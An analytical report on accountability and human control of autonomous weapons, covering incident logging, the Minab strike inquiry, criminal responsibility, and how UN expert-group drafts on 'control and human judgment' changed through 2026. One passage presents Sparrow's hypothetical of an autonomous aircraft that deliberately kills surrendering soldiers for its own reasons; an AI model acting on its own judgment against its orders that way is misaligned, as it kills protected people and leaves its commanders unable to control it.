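| 7 | The operator finishes with another munition's alarm and opens the image |
| 10 | The veto window closes and the munition begins a dive that nobody can stop |

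The operator had three seconds to view the image, not ten. If the sensor's original picture is sharp but the copy on the screen is blurred, the fault lies partly in the link or the display.

With the exact software version and threshold, engineers can rerun the recorded images through the recogniser and change one thing at a time. If the recogniser no longer matches the bus at the threshold the legal reviewers approved, someone's later change contributed to the strike. If it still does, the flaw was present at approval. The mission order should show the search area and the age of the last survey.

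Investigators will probably need files from several organisations. The unit has the mission order, an intelligence agency may have the survey, and the manufacturer may have the training data.

When the munition explodes, it also destroys any data it has not transmitted. Designers could have it send a still image and a score when it matches a target, but jamming would block the transmission. A recorder that survived the explosion might help investigators, though it might also help an enemy who found it first. Without a transmission or a recorder, investigators have only the wreckage and what people wrote down before launch.

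No treaty specifies what an autonomous weapon must record, and an inquiry cannot reconstruct a decision an operator made in three seconds if nobody logged it. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may violate international humanitarian law, but the group dropped traceability from the text.

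### Who sees the findings

The American inquiry into the strike on the school in Minab shows how findings can be delayed. The weapon was a cruise missile, not an autonomous one, but an inquiry into an autonomous weapon would face the same obstacles. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the imagery and intelligence. An American official said that the separate investigation replaced it, while another source said that both could have run at the same time.

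The investigating officer submitted a report in April. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the service members involved had told investigators, although Cohen's sources thought it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid mistakes. Congress had not received the report by July. In October, the defence secretary's advisers told staff that it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story. The report is said to blame flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI. The finding about AI weakens the early official view that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

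Delay is particularly harmful when the fault is in software, because every copy has it. If one flight in 500 repeats the mistake that led to the bus strike, and the army flies 40 missions a day, it will hit another civilian vehicle every 12 or 13 days on average. At that rate, the army would hit about five more during a two-month inquiry that releases nothing until it ends.

Designers need the pictures of the bus within days so that they can test other munitions with the same software. Trainers need the timeline, which shows that four munitions were too many for one operator when alarms overlapped. Neither group needs to know who was at fault. For this reason, civil aviation keeps the search for an accident's causes separate from the question of blame. An army could do the same and send out safety warnings while a criminal inquiry continues.

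### Responsibility under present law

Governments agree that people remain responsible for autonomous weapons, but *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin) points out that the policy debate has paid little attention to how this would work in practice. The law has separate rules for holding states and individuals responsible.

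A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody can prove that a particular soldier meant any harm. In the bus case, the state's liability would depend mainly on whether the army took all feasible precautions. An honest mistake after proper checks might not break any rule, but relying on a day-old survey when a drone was available to make a new one probably would be a violation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Minab, treating the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

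Enforcement is much weaker than the rule. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. According to Crust News, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" in September to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The State Department replied that it did not consider the report credible.

Individuals are harder to convict. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor normally has to prove both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that foreseeing a risk and accepting it is not enough. A commander may know that one flight in 500 will hit a civilian vehicle without knowing that a particular flight will. The commander can expect about ten such strikes over 5,000 flights, but a court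 would probably look at the attack in the charge rather than the whole campaign. In an article summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the legal scholar Marta Bo finds that prosecutors often could not meet even a lower standard that covered conscious risk-taking, because autonomy changes what operators know when they act.

The operator's possible crime is failing to stop the strike. The bus example resembles one in the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, where a weapon set for tanks attacks a bus full of civilians. Whether letting the strike go ahead can count as committing a crime depends partly on how the law defines that crime. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), liability for an omission seems to be limited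 to crimes defined by a result. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks by the death or serious injury they cause, whereas the Rome Statute defines them by the conduct of directing or launching the attack. An operator who recognised the bus and deliberately let the countdown run might therefore be guilty under the Protocol's definition but not the Statute's. The operator in the log had only three seconds and a poor image, and so is probably not guilty under either definition.

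A commander who knowingly sends the weapon against civilians commits the crime directly. Commanders are also liable for crimes by subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. That rule does not apply if the operator committed no crime, because the munition is not a subordinate. Armies also have their own disciplinary standards, but according to The Cove, published Australian doctrine does not yet set one for a commander who orders a strike on an AI's recommendation.

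Developers are even more removed from the attack. They usually finish their work years before it, and very few intend a crime. Relatives of the victims could try to sue the manufacturer, but American contractors have a strong defence. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor is generally not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of.

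As of May 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system, according to *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025).

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Better laws would not remove the problem if nobody deserves the blame. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) argues that nobody will deserve it once weapons are autonomous enough. He imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI acts for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction.

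Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. To kill people without that is to treat them "like vermin". He then rules out each candidate:

- The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong target. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that they could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
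- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when ordering artillery fire. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the order does not determine what it does, and punishing the officer for its choice is unfair.
- The machine is not responsible because punishment requires someone who can suffer. A machine that could suffer in a morally serious way would be a kind of person, and sending it to war would no longer spare lives that matter.

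The closest parallel he finds is the child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control fully but is too immature to deserve punishment. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow's argument does not cover a recogniser that mistakes a bus for a tank, because such a system has no reasons of its own, and he accepts that existing weapons are still comparable to artillery. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further, contending that his argument is flawed and that fully autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

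The claim that the commander is always responsible is easier to defend if the commander is blamed for releasing the weapon rather than for its choice of target. If the commander could predict roughly what it would do, they are responsible for the result as they would be for artillery fire. If not, launching it was already wrong, and the GGE on LAWS's draft would prohibit using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Either way, someone made a decision that others can judge. This seems to settle most of the question of moral responsibility, but it means blaming the commander for a reckless launch rather than a deliberate killing, and the Rome Statute generally does not punish recklessness.

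Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance, as a "blank check". This partly answers the worry about fairness, since the person volunteered. It is less clear that agreeing to take the blame makes someone blameworthy. Resigning after a massacre may also be a fairly light penalty for a minister who accepted responsibility for 10,000 munitions.

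The state can accept responsibility too, and it can pay compensation and change its methods, which an individual officer usually cannot. But Sparrow also thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and they cannot learn this from a government that withholds its own inquiry.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without committing a crime. On his view, as Bo describes it, the responsibility gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger. The gap could be measured by the number of wrongful strikes that go unpunished or by their share of all wrongful strikes. Suppose human crews carry out ten wrongful strikes and courts punish someone for one of them, while autonomous weapons carry out four and nobody is punished. The number of unpunished strikes falls from nine to four, but the share rises from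 90 to 100 per cent. Heller's argument is strong if the number matters, but relatives of the dead may care more about the share.

Bo accepts that a gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human and machine errors, because people and software now cause errors together and armies publish few figures on human mistakes. She wants criminal law to deal with the combined system of people and machines. Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over the weapon. That is too simple for the bus case, where a better screen and more time would have made it fairer to blame the operator but would not have revealed who changed the threshold.

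### Blame and the nearest operator

In practice, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little real control, as Elish (2019) observes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

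Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the operators, misled by another reading, shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, but newspapers blamed mainly "human error". Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

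The same could easily happen after the bus strike. The order gave the operator a veto and the operator didn't use it, so a log that records only button presses would seem to prove negligence and would make the crumple zone worse. A country's own military law may also punish negligence that falls short of a war crime, which would make the operator easier to charge than an engineer who left the company years ago. With the full log, responsibility would also extend to the people who assigned four munitions to one person, set the threshold and approved the display.

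Elish picked well-known accidents to illustrate her idea, so they do not show how often the pattern occurs. The inquiry into the Vincennes found nobody culpable, despite the crew's mistakes. Officials attributed the error at Minab to people rather than new technology, as Elish would expect, but they did not attribute it to whoever launched the missile. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence for "expediency", and an official described failures at several levels going back years.

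A missile crew that receives coordinates has no duty to check for a school, but the plant operators and the safety driver had formal power to step in. Blame may therefore fall hardest on people with a nominal veto, a role that many proposals for human supervision would create. The other danger is that blame is spread so widely that no one bears it. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, quoted by Bo, describe strikes after which the commander blames the intelligence, the analyst blames the commander, and everyone feels innocent.

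### Effects on operators

Supervising a machine may gradually make people worse at the job they are meant to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the ironies of automation, because the operator gets little practice while the machine does the routine work, yet has to handle the hardest cases when it fails. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues offers some evidence from medicine. When doctors at four Polish centres did colonoscopies without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of them before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Weapon operators might lose skill faster, because doctors still see patients every day while an operator may go months without a real alarm. Regular drills with the recogniser switched off would help operators keep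 their skills and show whether they can still identify vehicles unaided.

Evidence on moral distress comes mostly from drone crews who choose the targets or fire the weapons themselves. In a 2014 survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators by Chappelle and colleagues, 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than many estimates for troops returning from combat, but the survey relied on what serving personnel were willing to report, and people can feel severe guilt without having the disorder.

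It is unclear whether autonomy would make this better or worse. Some operators may feel less responsible because the machine chose the target, while others may feel responsible for a death they had no real chance to prevent. The operator in the bus case might believe for years that a quicker reaction would have saved 14 people, unless the army shares the log and explains that there were only three seconds to react.

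## What the UN expert group has examined, agreed and removed

Governments have discussed human-machine interaction in the UN expert group for most of its existence. They agreed fairly early that people must keep a role, and have argued ever since about what that role is and how much of it to write down.

### From an agenda item to a draft text

The parties to the CCW first took up autonomous weapons in 2013. According to Digital Watch, they held expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 before creating the GGE. In 2018 the group put human-machine interaction on its agenda, under an item about the human element in the use of lethal force. The American paper on human judgement took its title from that item. The group's chair at the time, Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, drew a diagram of the stages at which people influence a weapon, from political direction before development to assessment after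 an attack.

The group listed ten possible guiding principles that year and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019. The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November. Under the new principle, this interaction can differ in form and can happen at different points in a weapon's life, but it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with IHL. Its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. A government that thinks good design and a lawful launch order are enough can endorse this principle, and so can one that wants a person to approve every strike.

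Over the next few years, delegations argued mostly about what kind of document to write. Digital Watch lists proposals for a binding treaty, a non-binding instrument, a clarification of existing law, a combination of prohibitions and regulations, and no new measures. The group's 2023 report named some practical measures, including limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of an operation.

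In November 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the kind of instrument (United Nations, 2025). Robert in den Bosch took over as chair, and at the second session of 2024 he proposed the rolling text, a draft he revised as delegations commented. The group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years, so he also held many informal consultations.

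### Whether control has to be direct

The rolling text's main standard was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A background paper that in den Bosch submitted in 2025 covers how this standard relates to a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and engaging targets. The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. That year he asked delegations, among other questions, whether people always need direct control over those functions.

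If the answer is yes, the result would be close to a ban, because requiring direct control at those moments would forbid using the weapons autonomously. If the answer is no, governments have to decide which indirect forms of control, such as limits set before launch, are enough.

By 2026 even some strong supporters of human control had accepted that it need not always be direct. The ICRC asks for control over a weapon's effects, not necessarily over the weapon itself. In a transcribed UN debate during the group's last week, Canada said control could be direct or indirect, before or during an attack, and that people have to judge how much the situation requires. One proposed amendment would have had people keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which it said contradicts the notion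 of autonomy.

The report that the group adopted in September 2026 seems to settle whether human control can be indirect. A week later, at the meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy summarised the report as recognising control that people exercise "directly or indirectly". The argument then moved to which indirect measures a state has to take, and whether any particular measure is required.

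### Three versions of the clauses on control

Three texts show how the clauses changed in less than a year: the GGE on LAWS's rolling text of 18 December 2025, the draft report that its chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated on 7 July 2026, and the final report. The group officially adopted the final report on 4 September, but the chair stopped the clock that evening, and Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

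The July column below draws on descriptions by the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and delegations. The September column relies on what Human Rights Watch, the chair and delegations said about the final report:

| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main standard | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
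| Law that the use of LAWS must follow | International law, in particular IHL | Applicable international law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethical considerations | People give them due regard | A human can assess them | No reference |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No reference | Required | No reference |
| Changes to mission parameters | None that are significant without human intervention | Only a human can make them | Missing or incomplete, according to France |
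| Making and transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | States shall refrain, with narrow exceptions | A paragraph on the subject | No paragraph |
| Bias | Prevent and mitigate it in data and in operators | Prevent and mitigate it | Probably still a measure |

The July draft set stricter requirements for the technology than the December text but gave commanders more freedom in choosing targets, since it no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objects.

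### "Control and human judgment"

During the last session, In den Bosch suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" to reconcile delegations' views. "Human" naturally applies to both nouns in the original order, but in the new one only the judgement has to be human.

Israel had objected to the old phrase because, read as a single concept, it might suggest that people must continuously control the system's operation. The United Kingdom supported the change because, it argued, human mechanisms of control are only one part of what keeps a weapon lawful, and states also rely on rules governing the people and technical measures governing the weapon. A person judges what an attack will do, and measures of control then put that judgement into effect.

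Portugal said that control must be inherently human. In a statement on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked delegations to attach "human" to both words. Greece also preferred the old word order, but could accept the new one because the draft went on to clarify that humans exercise the control.

Suppose a munition disarms itself when it leaves a box of 4 by 4 kilometres. On the British view, the box is a measure of control, and the commander exercises human judgement by deciding that an attack inside it would be lawful. Someone who insists on human control can reply that nobody controls what happens inside the box after launch. The old phrase supports that reply a little better, but not decisively, because the commander did set the box's limits.

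The new word order probably matters less than the dispute over it suggests. When France described the adopted text a week later, it also understood the text to reaffirm human control over autonomous systems. But the change makes it harder for a future negotiator to cite the phrase as agreement that someone must supervise the weapon in flight. The main standard also no longer includes "context-appropriate", but the idea moved to a separate paragraph on the circumstances that people have to consider.

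### Requirements or options

Delegations argued at least as hard over the list of measures that follows the standard. According to Human Rights Watch, the list in the July draft included a responsible chain of command, operational limits, human control over changes to the mission and a means of deactivating the weapon. The draft also included a limit on the number of engagements, according to the same organization, but the chair's suggestions during the session left it out. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored, and the ICRC said it gives concrete guidance on the scale of an operation.

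Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC thought every measure on the list should apply to every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It pointed out that the draft was already lenient, since it set no maximum area or duration, and some measures required users only to be able to do something, not always to do it. Canada disagreed because it regarded the measures as neither existing obligations nor a list that must be applied in full.

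If the measures are cumulative, the munition that searches for tanks over an empty valley without a radio link needs a limited area and flight time and also some way to deactivate or neutralise it. Its self-disarming timer therefore becomes a requirement. On Canada's reading, a state could decide that the empty valley and the short flight were enough and leave the timer out. Most armies would probably include one anyway, but a cheap drone might not have it.

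The adopted text seems closer to Canada's position. Before the adoption, Türkiye listed paragraphs of the draft that use "must", but not the one containing these measures. Türkiye did not say its list was complete, so the omission only suggests that the paragraph did not use "must". The American delegation later said the measures "can support" compliance with IHL.

### What the group removed

The terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability were missing from the December 2025 text. Participants noticed this at an online consultation in January, as Acheson (2026) describes in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The terms returned in the July draft, where the ICRC found them in paragraph 39(c). In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript, that some delegations did not consider the terms in paragraph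 39 to be agreed terms under IHL or to have a shared meaning. He kept them because they mattered to many other delegations, and added an explanation of what they meant in this context. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report contains none of the four terms.

The objection is reasonable for "explainable", because an engineer might want to know which features of an image produced a match, while an operator needs a reason that takes two seconds to read. The objection is weaker for "traceable", which can mean that the weapon keeps a usable log. If the word was too vague, delegations could have listed what the log should contain.

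Even after the deletions, the report still implies some predictability and reliability. The ICRC read paragraph 39(c) together with a ban on using LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. That ban appears to have survived, and a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. The report does not imply traceability in the same way, because a munition might behave exactly as its crew expects and still leave no record of why it struck a particular target.

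Human Rights Watch reports that the final text also lacks the December draft's reference to design and development, when engineers choose the target profile and often the threshold. The loss is only partial, because the chair says the report contains risk-mitigation measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and Türkiye's statement refers to a paragraph on legal reviews. But a reviewer who finds a fault in a finished weapon can usually do little except reject it or restrict its use.

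The reference to ethical considerations was also removed, which Panama regretted after the adoption. Under the December text, a human assessing the legal obligations was only to give "due regard" to ethics. Without this reference, a delegation that objects on grounds of dignity to weapons aimed at people has to find support elsewhere in the report.

Accounts of the change in applicable law differ slightly. Human Rights Watch writes that the report narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL. The chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include human rights law where it applies in wartime. He took the phrase from the CCW's preamble, and it is close to one that the United States and the United Kingdom had suggested. It looks like a compromise between Bangladesh, which wanted a broad reference that also covered criminal law and state responsibility,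 and Israel, which wanted IHL alone. It offers less protection than a broad reference would to people whom police might target with such weapons in peacetime.

In den Bosch removed the paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and related issues. In the December version, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. He preferred to leave the matter to future negotiations.

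A week after the adoption, France said experts should also do more work on legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, the technical side of testing, and how accountability works in practice. The United States, too, listed the review of modifications as unfinished. The examples of a changed threshold and a retrained recogniser suggest that these questions are difficult for any government.

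The group may have changed the clause on mission parameters very late. Türkiye's statement, made hours before the adoption, still referred to "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being" in connection with paragraph 36(d). A week later, France listed mission parameters among the missing elements. Either the group deleted the clause that night, or it kept wording that France considered incomplete.

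### Automation bias and interfaces

In December the group had asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". It had also asked them to provide guidance, training and understandable human-machine interfaces to promote accountability and reduce the risk of unintended engagements.

The draft still contained some protection against bias on 3 September, when Armenia welcomed its "safeguards concerning reliability and bias". Human Rights Watch did not mention bias or interfaces in its account of the deletions, and neither did France in its list of gaps. Panama and Austria regretted various losses but did not name these two. Both clauses therefore probably survived in some form. The evidence is stronger for bias than for interfaces, though Armenia may have meant biased data rather than operators who trust a machine too much.

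Another change in the last week affects operators more clearly. The December text called on states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. In den Bosch amended the later draft to say that states should ensure these *can be* understood, because understanding itself is "difficult to ensure". His summary of the adopted report uses the same wording. This is easier to comply with, since an army could satisfy it by providing a clear manual, even if many operators never learned what it said. Under the December wording, the army would have had good reason to test whether they understood the weapon.

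### What governments think they agreed to

Türkiye's statement, which the United Nations also transcribed, is the most detailed record of a government's reservations. Türkiye accepted "control and human judgment" on the understanding that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It read each "must" as referring to a state's existing obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it would carry out legal reviews only in line with its own obligations. It also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data, which would matter to anyone hoping to use the report to get access to a recogniser's labels.

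Russia still wants to let states decide the forms and methods of human control. At the September meeting it called human control an important element in complying with IHL, but it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons have big advantages. Russia's support for human control commits it to very little if each state may choose the form of control and nobody else may assess the choice.

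The United States has long resisted control as a standard, yet it praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment" in complying with IHL. The new word order probably helped, because it allows control to be one of several ways to carry out a human judgement. The United States wants the group to continue its work by spelling out how existing rules apply and exchanging information on national practice. It also proposed subgroups for particular legal or technical issues, which might give specialists more time than delegations have in plenary.

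Austria said more bluntly that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of work on the text. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening it. On 3 September, Switzerland had called the revised draft a minimum and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil had called further dilution "untenable". More deletions followed, but both governments still joined the consensus.

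Governments that wanted a treaty had little choice but to accept the weaker text. Without a report, the Review Conference in November would have had no agreed text to build on. Governments content with existing law could accept that outcome, so the rule of consensus gives them much more influence over the wording. Human Rights Watch faced the same problem, though it was not a negotiating party. On 1 September it said that anything weaker than the July draft would undo the progress of the previous years, but after the report was adopted it called the weaker text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

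The ICRC had asked states to keep the July text as a baseline and begin negotiating in 2027. It particularly wanted to preserve the detailed measures on human judgement and control and the requirements for testing and predictability. The outcome included the start of an agreed structure but left out several of the details the ICRC had described as essential.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

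Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 55 per cent). Midway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The counts measure slightly different things, since a state can want a treaty without accepting this text as its basis, but each is higher than the last.

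None of this changed the voting rule. The week of talks ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a Guardian report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. The Guardian and Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attribute the failure to Russian objections, while Jurist also names the United States.

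The group's mandate for 2027 and 2028 is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, binding or not. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. Under the new mandate, governments could in principle write a treaty, but they could also spend the two years on a political declaration or fail to agree on anything.

The new mandate looks more like what the United States requested in September than what Austria wanted. The United States called for several years of work, with more meeting time each year, to develop an instrument. Austria warned that another mandate for deliberation would settle none of the outstanding issues. Panama doubted that such a group would be worth its cost and suggested giving it no more than five days of meetings, half of what the group had each year from 2024 to 2026.

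Governments that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, where no single state could stop them, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. South Africa, India and South Korea had all argued in September against splitting the work between forums. South Korea said the major military states need to take part. A treaty without those states would not bind many of the armies most likely to use these weapons, although it might still put pressure on them.

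## Which dimensions expert forums cover and which they omit

The GGE's September 2026 report is the most detailed text on autonomous weapons that governments have agreed on. Several other forums deal with how people and military machines work together, but they cover a wider range of systems, usually in less detail.

### The other forums

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block it, but its resolutions do not bind governments. It has mostly referred work on autonomous weapons back to the GGE. In 2025, 156 states voted in committee for a resolution that calls on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

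The General Assembly has also started a separate process on military AI in general. States, researchers and campaigners met in Geneva for three days in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls this the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States had voted against the resolution that led to the meeting and did not attend. The meeting ended without agreed conclusions, although Vestner and Cleobury write that most states wanted a new UN process to follow it.

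The Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, which companies also attend. The organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a *Blueprint for Action*. Under the blueprint, people remain responsible for military AI, and personnel should be able to understand and trace its outputs. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the outcome document. The United States and China did not endorse it. Kenya plans to host the fourth summit in April 2027.

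In its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, the summits' expert commission urged governments to build legal and ethical requirements into military AI from the start of development. The report is advice to governments, which did not negotiate its text.

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

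Reaching Critical Will lists a 2025 working paper in which Brazil presented the GGE with a standard from the IEEE, an international association of engineers, for ethically driven robots. The comparison below omits this standard because it defines a shared vocabulary for robots in general and does not cover how soldiers operate weapons.

### What each forum covers

The table lists the main points at which people and autonomous weapons affect each other. The GGE column draws on the group's 2019 guiding principles, its December 2025 draft, its debates, and what participants said about the September 2026 report. The next column relies on the account of the June 2026 meeting in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026). The last column covers NATO's 2021 principles and the 2024 REAIM blueprint.

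"Agreed" means governments have adopted a text that covers the subject, even if only in general terms. "Discussed" includes draft clauses that they dropped or may have dropped. "Not found" means the subject does not appear in these documents, though another document from the same forum may well cover it. "Not found" is particularly weak evidence for the June meeting, because one article cannot fully cover thirteen sessions.

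| Dimension | GGE | UN meeting on military AI, June 2026 | NATO and REAIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements and target profiles | Discussed: whether "identify" includes writing a profile | Discussed: design as part of the life cycle | Agreed in general: "well-defined use cases" (NATO) |
| Data | Probably agreed: reduce bias | Discussed, mostly as a technical input | Agreed: reduce bias (both) |
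| Testing with operators | Discussed: testing in the December draft; operators' part not found | Not found | Agreed: testing (both); operators' part not found |
| Legal review | Agreed | Not found | Agreed: encouraged (REAIM) |
| Limits before launch | Agreed, probably as options | Not found | Not found |
| Interfaces | Discussed: December draft, fate unclear | Not found | Agreed in general (NATO) |
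| Workload and machines per person | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Time to decide | Discussed: Singapore on air defence | Not found | Not found |
| Deference | Probably agreed: reduce automation bias | Not found | Agreed in general: personnel should understand outputs (REAIM) |
| Training and skill loss | Discussed: training in the December draft; skill loss not found | Not found | Agreed: training (REAIM); skill loss not found |
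| Decision-support systems | Discussed, but outside the characterisation | Discussed | Agreed: both texts cover military AI in general |
| Lost or hostile-controlled links | Agreed: consider hacking (2019); lost links not found | Not found | Agreed: cyber security (REAIM); lost links not found |
| Updates and learning | Discussed: France and the United States want more work | Not found | Agreed in general: testing throughout the life cycle (NATO) |
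| Records and investigation | Discussed: investigation in the December draft; traceability removed | Not found | Agreed: traceability (both) |
| Effects on operators | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| People facing the weapon | Agreed: existing protection of civilians; ban on targeting people only discussed | Discussed: human rights, briefly | Agreed in general: human rights law (NATO) |

The GGE's entry on deference is based partly on a UN transcript of a statement from the group's final week. In it, a delegation listed provisions on "the automation bias" among those it wanted to keep, so the draft still covered the subject at that point.

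A government can address most of the agreed subjects with documents, such as a legal review, a list of limits or a policy on bias. The rows with the fewest entries concern what an operator can manage on a given day, depending on the number of weapons and the seconds available.

### Workload, time and the state of the operator

Munitions that fire unless vetoed clearly fall within the GGE's characterisation of an autonomous weapon, and one person may be watching twenty of them. The definition therefore does not explain why workload is missing.

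Secrecy is a better explanation. If an operator could check only four alarms a minute, for example, an enemy who knew this could send six decoys a minute to leave some alarms unchecked. Governments also say little about how long their staff spend on each target, as the wars in Gaza and Iran showed.

But secrecy only justifies withholding the numbers. Governments faced the same problem with legal reviews, and the GGE on LAWS's December draft encouraged them to exchange practices while "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial restrictions. They could have treated workload the same way.

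The legal vocabulary of the talks probably matters more. Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that some delegations at the March 2026 session opposed concepts such as human control because existing IHL texts do not contain them. Pakistan replied that the safeguards should be judged by whether they meet the challenges of this century. The ICRC likewise wanted the draft to add specific measures, not only restate the law. A clause on workload would face the same objection and have far fewer supporters than human control does.

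The make-up of delegations may also play a part. The group's 2023 mandate calls for "expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects", as quoted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement by In den Bosch at a UN meeting in New York in 2025. A psychologist who studies attention could count as a military or technological expert, but no government has to bring one. Joris and colleagues report that most of the invited discussants at the June 2026 meeting specialised in humanitarian law, and think this partly explains why human rights law got so little attention. It might also explain why workload was not discussed.

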